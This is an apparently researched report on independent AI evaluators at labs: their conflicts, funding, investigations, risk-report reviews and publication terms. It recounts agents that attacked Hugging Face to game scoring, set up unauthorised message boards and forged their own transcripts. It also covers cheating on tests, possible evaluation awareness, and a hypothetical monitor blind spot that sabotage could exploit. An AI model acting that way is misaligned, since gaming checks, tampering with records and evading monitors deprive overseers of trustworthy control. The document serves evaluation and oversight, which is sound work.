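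OpenAI's protocols for its four assessments include a section on "conflict disclosures & cool off periods", OpenAI's announcement shows. A conflict disclosure is a statement of ties that could bias someone's judgement. For an embedded evaluator, a useful one would cover:

- shares or options in any AI company
- past jobs at the lab, and any current talks about a future one
- close relatives or partners who work there
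- other labs that pay or have recently paid the evaluator or its organisation

A disclosure's usefulness depends on who reads it as well as on what it contains. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, but it has more reason to worry about ties to Anthropic than about ties to OpenAI itself. The evaluator's own organisation should therefore check for ties to the lab and disclose any that remain in its report. To give individuals some privacy, the report could omit names and state only that, for example, one of six team members had worked at the lab within the past two years.

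A cooling-off period is a time after an engagement during which an evaluator may not take certain other work. Labs want evaluators barred from working for rivals during this period, to protect trade secrets. The public is more worried that an evaluator who hopes for a highly paid job at the lab will go easy on it. A ban on working for rivals doesn't prevent this, and may make it more likely by leaving the lab under evaluation as one of the few places the evaluator can go next. A rule that protects independence would bar the evaluator from joining that lab for a time after the engagement, and bar the lab from making an offer during it.

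An evaluator who must wait a year after a four-month engagement before entering a rival lab is barred for three times as long as the engagement lasted. Few people have the skills for this work, so long waits could leave labs without qualified evaluators and discourage researchers from embedding at all. Secrets about training also lose value as methods change, which is another reason to keep the ban on evaluating rivals short, perhaps three to six months. A year would be more suitable before taking a job at the lab one has just evaluated, since this restriction does the public very little harm.

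Labs may have trouble enforcing either kind of ban on individuals in California, where many labs have offices, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job. An evaluation organisation can still decide which staff to send where. It can also keep paying people while they wait, which makes the rule fairer and gives them less reason to break it.

### The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors

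Nobody has yet tested how payment affects AI evaluators, but economists have run a large experiment on a similar problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and send the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

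The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 factories, about half of which they randomly assigned to a new system. The other half continued to hire auditors as before. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
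- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old system to check the auditors' readings. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Even if every violation they reported was genuine, they had left out nearly nine in ten. Many of their false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had chosen the numbers to let factories pass.

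Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The more honest audits also led factories to cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the variation among factories.

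The trial is strong evidence that auditors whom companies choose and pay can produce worthless reports, and that changing their incentives can fix this quickly. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because the changes were introduced together and the main comparison cannot separate the effects of random assignment, pooled payment and repeated measurements. An AI scheme that copied only the pooled payment might achieve much less.

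Pollution is also far easier to check than a model's alignment. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two good evaluators could study the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had tried to deceive someone, and they have no comparable limit to check their answers against. The closest equivalent to a second reading would be having another team repeat a random sample of tests on the same checkpoint, or reread a sample of transcripts without knowing how the first team had classified them. Both are possible now and would catch invented or careless results, but not a decision to avoid an awkward question.

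Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. There are only a few leading AI labs and a few organisations able to evaluate them, and these have different skills. A lottery might assign specialists in biological weapons to study deception. It would be better for the lab and the evaluator to agree on the general subject, then choose at random which training runs, weeks of monitoring records or past incidents to examine, so that the lab could not steer the evaluators towards its best work.

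Gujarat's factories also had to be audited, and the regulator could punish those that exceeded the limits. AI labs admit evaluators voluntarily, so a lab that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse it access. Random assignment would probably need either a law requiring labs to accept the evaluators or a promise to do so that a lab would be embarrassed to break.

### An illustration of a levy on revenue

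A levy is one way to build the pool that Anthropic says it would prefer. Suppose three hypothetical labs have yearly revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, and each pays 0.1% of its revenue into a fund.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Levy at 0.1% | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million | $100 million |
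| Spending on a standing team at the lab | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Evaluators at $500,000 each a year | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

The fund spends the remaining $40 million on work that no single lab would pay for. It could set aside $20 million to repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests, $15 million for unexpected incidents and $5 million for its own running costs.

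Lab A pays six times as much as Lab C but has a team of the same size, because the fund decides how much scrutiny each lab needs. If the team at Lab A publishes a damaging report, Lab A's bill stays the same. Under direct payment, Lab A could save $20 million by ending the contract. The levy would cost each lab 0.1% of its revenue. A rate of 0.2% would raise $200 million a year, the same as Anthropic's pledge alone if spread evenly over five years.

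If the levy were voluntary, Lab A would provide 60% of the money and could influence the fund just by hinting that it might leave. Governments could make payment compulsory, or the labs could sign a five-year contract. People who work for the labs should not sit on the board that awards the grants, though they could advise it on security. A levy based on revenue would also miss a new lab that trained a very dangerous model before it sold anything. A levy on computing spending would include that lab, but companies reveal less about such spending, and the fund would need the power to inspect their accounts.

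Hiring enough evaluators might be harder than funding them. The example requires 120 evaluators, more than twice METR's full-time staff. Many qualified people already work at the labs, so a fund that grew quickly would have to hire some of them to judge their former employers. The fund could start with smaller teams, assign former lab employees to labs where they haven't worked when possible, and save the unspent money to train new evaluators.

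## Carrying out an investigation or a review

METR has already done investigations and reviews, the two kinds of work that AI companies are most likely to want from embedded evaluators. In an investigation, evaluators use the records of an incident to try to establish what happened. In a review, they judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion the company has reached, such as a claim that a model poses little risk.

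### The Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI already using them internally?
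- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did this change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

The team planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The team asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited it back twice.

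| Visit | Transcripts | What the visit added |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | A first draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Approximate times for the agents' actions, and evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had forged parts of their own transcripts |

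All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report use the data from the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for providing that data and for letting nine of its researchers talk to the team in some depth while they were still dealing with the incident. But the original two-day plan would have produced a much weaker report.

### How the team noticed the missing transcripts

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. To check what this search had missed, the team picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it had.

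Three out of 15 is 20%, but with a sample this small, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Even at 48%, most of the attack would have been missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The team took another random sample of 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the larger set. METR concluded that these agents had written well over 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, it estimated that it could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

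Other evaluators should copy this method. If two systems have recorded the same events, a random sample from one record can reveal gaps in the other. But the method is only as reliable as the record used for the check. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks the agents probably did not change the messages in any important way but cannot rule it out.

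### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the full set contained nearly two billion words. Three people who each read 120,000 words every working day would need more than 20 years to read it all.

The team therefore had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and selected examples for the team to examine. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free and raised the team's usage limit tenfold over the three visits.

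METR describes three weaknesses in this approach. First, the analysis agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One left a lot of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Second, the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear. Third, the analysis agents might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

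Using a model from another developer for part of the reading would have reduced the third problem. OpenAI would have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a rival, but it could have run a model with public weights on its own machines.

The agents also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the team had little time to read the results of three of the 12 searches. An earlier search for deception had missed the forged transcript entries, which the team found only when it followed up on the results.

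The agents' work was more reliable where the team could test it. The transcripts did not say when each action took place, so the team used agents to build a method for estimating the times. It tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and comparing them with the estimates. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though one was about nine hours off. The test was easier than it should have been because the known times tend to cluster together. Still, it gave the team a measured error rate, which it did not have for the agents' descriptions of motives.

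### What the team found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of the unreleased research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its targets. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not used such a scorer. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. A search for attempts to warn a human found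 three to six agents that briefly considered doing so and none that did.

Agents had forged entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the forgeries the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the team would not have detected a perfect one. This matters for every evaluator, because transcripts are usually the main evidence of what an agent did. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record their AI systems' behaviour as critical to security.

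METR called its answers preliminary and said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could examine by hand. The number of agents on the board is one of the firmer findings, because a plain text search gives a similar number. The number of attackers depends on an AI classifier, and the account of their motives depends on excerpts that other agents selected and the team interpreted.

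### How the investigation compares with METR's procedure

METR had published its procedure for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The first part is meant to establish what the agents did and why, and the second to find the root cause in training. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though METR thought a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind.

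| Question in the procedure | Did the investigation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions? | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | In part; how well they worked was out of scope |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Yes |
| Did they deceive people or work together? | Yes |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
| Was the incident part of a broader pattern? | No |
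| Did particular training runs encourage the behaviour? | No |
| Would the company's planned fixes deal with the cause? | No |

The team came across clues to some of the unanswered questions. Several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests a broader pattern. One researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. METR could report these remarks but had no mandate to follow them up. It also could not test the main model's behaviour in other situations, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

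The seven questions also didn't cover OpenAI's decisions. Agents had used an earlier message board in late June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, switched to a fresh system, and approved a restart on 7 July. The new board appeared the next day. Investigators examining the company would have asked who approved the restart and what they knew about the first board. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, and relied on OpenAI's formal statement that it was missing no critical steps from the days in between.

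METR's inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents has produced no known report. As of 23 November, METR did not list one among its publications.

### How METR tests a written safety argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with a pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Claude models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR spent about ten weeks on its review, which Anthropic published alongside the report and an internal review.

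METR splits a report into its main claims and asks three questions about each one. Does the report give enough information? Does the reasoning support the claim? Does METR agree with the claim, given everything else it knows? The last two questions need separate answers because a claim can be true even when the reasoning given for it is bad. METR then grades each problem as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem casts real doubt on a claim, and a critical one is serious enough to change the report's main conclusion.

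Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, which made the company more confident that the model was not behaving deceptively in its tests. METR mostly agreed with the claim but pointed out that recognising a test may not be a complex task. A model could learn to do it in training and change its behaviour without writing down any reasoning, so the tests could be misleading even if Anthropic's claim was true. METR graded this problem as significant but not critical, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

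For the pilot, METR used some evidence that was not public, including sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, information about how Anthropic checked its monitors, and estimates of how much more computing had gone into one model than another. METR could not directly verify the estimates.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) shows that private evidence can both ease and raise a reviewer's concerns. Anthropic told METR that its own experiment on Opus 4.6's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered flaws.

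METR also used results from its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, in which it found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not checked the two models in the same way, but the results were still a reason to doubt that Anthropic's alignment tests had caught every kind of misbehaviour. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

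### The May 2026 review and the survey of 16 employees

METR's most critical review was of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The fear is that a model able to replace researchers could greatly speed up progress in AI or another dangerous field. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model causing a catastrophe this way was very low.

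Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed it could.

Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible, according to METR's March review. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. In fact, 15 people chose the lowest option after follow-up and one did not answer.

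METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was also far too broad. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand, so even 16 such answers would not show that the chance was very low.

METR thought several other features of the survey could have made the model look less capable:

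- Anthropic singled out for follow-up the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and these employees may have felt pressure to change their minds.
- The survey began by saying that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous level of ability in or out.
- The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- METR's own research suggests that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

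Even a perfect survey would have left two problems. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that AI research was likely to become dangerous first. It also looked only at full automation. If models carried out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up dramatically without meeting Anthropic's threshold.

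METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. METR agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such work, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research.

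This was a sensible way to judge the risk in May, but it would not have been available before release. The March review also relied partly on weeks of uneventful public use. A company deciding whether to release a model needs an argument that works without such evidence.

### What Anthropic changed in response

METR sends Anthropic a draft of each review, and Anthropic can correct its own report or supply more evidence before the review comes out. The table shows what happened in the first three reviews.

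| Review | METR's view of the conclusion | Effect of Anthropic's revisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed, and found the evidence sufficient | From 17 minor and 6 significant problems to 9 and 3, including some new ones | METR |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | METR removed 6 minor and 2 significant problems | METR |
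| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | METR expected to be able to remove 1 minor and 1 significant problem | METR |

In the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic say more about the differences between its models, and the final report included more detail. In March, Anthropic revised an argument that had focused mainly on reinforcement learning as a source of misalignment, after METR pointed out that other stages of training could also cause it.

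The two corrections METR expected in May were small. Anthropic would clarify that one employee had never answered the question directly, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR prepared two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed these corrections. It recommended that readers use the first, and promised a further update if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion.

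Neither correction addressed the breadth of the lowest answer or the focus on full automation. Similarly, in the earlier reviews, Anthropic could resolve many objections by explaining itself better, but those that called for new experiments tended to remain. METR warned in October 2025 that evaluation awareness might be distorting the alignment tests, and it raised much the same objection in March.

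Anthropic's next risk report, in August, raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR had accused the February report of overlooking acceleration short of full automation, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons to discuss it in August. METR published reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research on 20 October and 5 November.

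### SecureBio and the chapters on weapons

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the expertise to compare the risks in those fields with the risks in AI research. SecureBio's pilot review and its current one provide that expertise.

A specialist's review can find bad reasoning about biology, but it may miss failures in the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that a gap in one of the company's classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months, and links the gap to a change in Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A specialist who read only the earlier report could not have discovered the gap, because Anthropic didn't know about it when it wrote that report. To find such a gap, SecureBio would need records of which requests the classifier had checked.

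### What evaluators should ask about the evidence

Companies often base reassuring statements on checks of only part of the relevant activity. In March, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, covered about 10% of activity, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If the 10% is selected at random, the monitoring has a 90% chance of missing a single incident and a 59% chance of missing all of five unrelated incidents. When a company says it found nothing, evaluators should therefore ask what share of activity it checked.

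Anthropic tried to scan all its reinforcement learning tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff looked at those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which substantially reduced METR's concern. Readers of the risk report would have needed to know about the failed scans to judge the result for themselves.

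Even accurate summaries can hide weaknesses. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it had little basis for judging whether anyone had pressured them. The survey's questions were much more useful, because they showed a problem with the lowest answer that a reader could not detect from a statement that nobody believed the model met the threshold. Evaluators should ask for the original questions, answers and records for any result that an argument depends on.

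Evaluators also need time to use the data they receive. In the Hugging Face investigation, the most important data of the first visit arrived on the last day, and the team could make up for the delay only because OpenAI invited it back. An agreement could guarantee a second visit, or start the allotted time only once the company has delivered the data. It should also set aside time for a second round of requests, since evaluators usually have to study the first records before they can tell what is missing.

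## Negotiating redactions and publishing the findings

Once evaluators have a draft, the company usually reads it before the public does. What the company can do next depends on which of four powers the agreement gives it:

- Comment: it can suggest changes, which the evaluators are free to ignore.
- Redaction: it can remove particular information.
- Delay: it can postpone publication.
- Veto: it can stop publication altogether.

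"Editorial control" can refer to any of the last three, so an agreement should deal with each power by name.

### What readers can infer under each power

A report is easiest to trust when the company can comment on it and point out mistakes, but the evaluators have the final say over every sentence. Comments can still change how a report reads. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters. They said the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions.

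If the company can redact the report, readers may learn what the evaluators concluded without being able to check it. The breadth of the company's right to redact matters a great deal, as does whether the evaluators can say that something is missing. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an evaluator sees inside a lab is confidential, so a clause like this can work much like a veto if the company decides what counts as confidential.

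Redactions can also be minor. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of how OpenAI had assessed the risks of gpt-oss, its models with public weights. To show how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations, METR had compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. The removal did not change METR's conclusions. Readers could still find OpenAI's own account of which recommendations it had followed, but they lost one way of checking it.

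A delayed report can be accurate but out of date. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August and announced the results on 22 October. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had by then patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. Some delay was desirable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would have helped attackers. But readers of a late report need to know when the tests took place and whether the company still uses the tested system.

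A company's power to veto publication distorts the set of published reports, even if each one is honest. If five of ten evaluations find a serious problem and companies block four of those five, the public sees six reports, five of them reassuring. Evaluators may also leave out whatever seems likely to provoke a refusal, so a veto can suppress findings even when no company uses it. A critical report deserves particular attention when the company could have blocked it and chose not to.

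### The October negotiations

In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". By mid-October, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

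Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. But for new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

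These replies leave much of the story undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covered only approval of the full text. By 8 October, only one anonymous person had described the change, but the terms Anthropic announced a week later fit that account, at least for METR. No public source explains why Anthropic changed its position.

Anthropic has reason to be cautious with new evaluators, who may misunderstand an internal test and publish something false. A right to comment would let it point out such mistakes, whereas a right to approve also lets it suppress correct findings. The approval right applies to these new evaluators, whose independence the public has had the least chance to judge. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost",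 whether or not anyone says so.

Evaluators were making their own demands at the time. The researchers' open letter called for independent control of findings, and by then it had more than 200 signatures, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators publish promptly and be open about redactions and limits on their access, Reuters reports.

### METR's right to publish on Anthropic

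The next day, Anthropic announced that METR could publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. According to UA.News, these include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information itself.

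These are the strongest publication rights that any embedded evaluator is known to have. The redactions should rarely weaken METR's reports, because METR probably cannot see those three kinds of information anyway. If Anthropic interpreted a category too broadly to hide something embarrassing, METR could object in public, so readers would at least know about the dispute.

The exact boundary is still unclear. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it cannot make public, but the reported categories include neither. Either METR is allowed to publish such details or the list of categories is incomplete. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the clause.

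METR's rights do not extend to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, in the lowest of the company's three tiers, still needs approval to publish.

### What OpenAI can remove

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its two reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Findings based on conversations with staff need either independent confirmation or an attestation from OpenAI.

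The rule about unfavourable findings is useful, but it depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. An embarrassing finding will nearly always include some confidential detail, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality to remove something it wanted to remove anyway. Apollo is better protected by its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo has also shown that it will criticise OpenAI in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised, which OpenAI disputed.

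Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it before release and request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". This wording is much broader than Anthropic's categories, since most of what Transluce sees at OpenAI will be non-public. Transluce can say so if the restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions.

Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This amounts to a veto over a whole subject, which matters because about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception well in released models but missed it in the internal one, its public report could include only the favorable result. A better rule would let the ban lapse when OpenAI releases the model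 or after a fixed period, perhaps six months.

The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This lets a body with authority over the company act on findings that the public cannot see, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether the committee acted.

METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for their summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier work, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. OpenAI's statement to Reuters about disclosing major redactions was therefore not true of every engagement.

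| Engagement | What the company can keep out | What evaluators can say about it | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged information and architecture | What kind of information is missing, and whether they agree with its removal | Reuters; UA.News |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole report, since it needs approval | Not stated | Reuters |
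| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | Transluce |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement | The Straits Times |

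### Deadlines and disputes

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it first raises the dispute with its OpenAI contact. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that is not enough, to the committee directly. The same process covers disputes about access.

This is better than no process, and the committee can judge a disputed passage in context because it will have the unredacted findings. But the dispute stays within OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it. Transluce's announcement does not say whether the committee can overrule the executives, or what happens to the passage if the two sides still disagree.

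It also gives no deadline for OpenAI's review. Without one, a company with no formal right of delay could still hold up a report by raising repeated objections. Reuters' account of METR's terms at Anthropic does not mention a deadline either, although METR had asked the day before for timely publication.

An agreement could give the company 30 days to request redactions, after which the evaluators would publish with any disputed passages blacked out. They could restore those passages later if they won the dispute. If the company needed longer to fix a security flaw, it could ask to delay only the passage describing the flaw.

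### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, so METR used a different process. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report.

METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. This improved on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit certain reports for approval.

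The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note, so readers cannot assume that nothing was redacted where there is no note.

Each company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, without METR telling anyone. This in effect gave each company a veto over its own part of the report. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its private report, readers would not know. METR could prevent hidden withdrawals next time by naming every participant at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

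METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. This need was one reason for the option to withdraw silently, and it made METR less willing to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

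Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing. Avoiding comparisons between companies harms readers more, because customers and lawmakers would like to know whether one company is much more careless than the others. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour helps readers decide how far to trust them. But readers cannot tell how many redactions METR would have contested if it had not needed the companies' goodwill.

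A commenter on the report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true of routine assessments, but after a serious incident a company may badly need an outsider to vouch for its account. Evaluators should try to negotiate their general publication terms at that point.

### A finding that loses its evidence

In a hypothetical case, a company claims that its monitoring would catch at least 90% of sabotage attempts by an unreleased model that its staff use. Evaluators test this with 500 harmless imitations of sabotage. The monitor catches 285 of the 300 that use ordinary tools (95%), but none of the 200 that go through an internal programming tool it does not cover. Overall, it catches 57%, so the evaluators conclude that the claim is false.

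The company first removes the tool's name and the explanation of how to use it without being detected. These redactions take out only what an attacker would need, and the conclusion holds because readers can still see from the numbers that the claim is false.

The lab then removes the breakdown by tool. The 57% figure still refutes the claim, but readers may think the monitor misses sabotage at random about two times in five, when a model that discovered the gap could escape notice every time. The evaluators should add that most of the failures had a single cause, so that readers know the problem is serious but may be easy to fix.

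If the company removes every number, the evaluators can report only that the monitor fell well short of 90%, and readers have to trust them. Readers still have some reason to do so if the evaluators have a good record and ran the test themselves, but the evaluators need to disclose that the numbers were removed. They could write, "The company removed the results of this test for security reasons. We saw them, and they clearly contradict its claim. We think the totals could have been public."

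The most dangerous redaction removes everything about the programming tool, including the 200 failures. The remaining text would be accurate, but readers would see only that the monitor caught 285 of 300 attempts, or 95%, and the company's claim would appear to be true. The evaluators should publish that figure only with a warning beside it. If the company will not allow a warning, they should remove the figure and say that redactions prevent them from publishing a fair verdict on the claim.

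Evaluators can test for this problem by giving the redacted draft to a colleague who has not seen the evidence. If the colleague reaches a different conclusion from the evaluators, the draft is misleading.

The actual agreements would treat this finding differently. At Anthropic, METR could probably publish the numbers, since they do not belong to any of the reported categories. OpenAI could require Apollo to remove them as confidential evidence, though Apollo could say how the removal affected its conclusion. Transluce could not publish any of it because the model is unreleased. Under the terms of the summer monitoring test, the evaluators could not have revealed on their own that OpenAI had removed anything.

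### Which secrets are worth keeping

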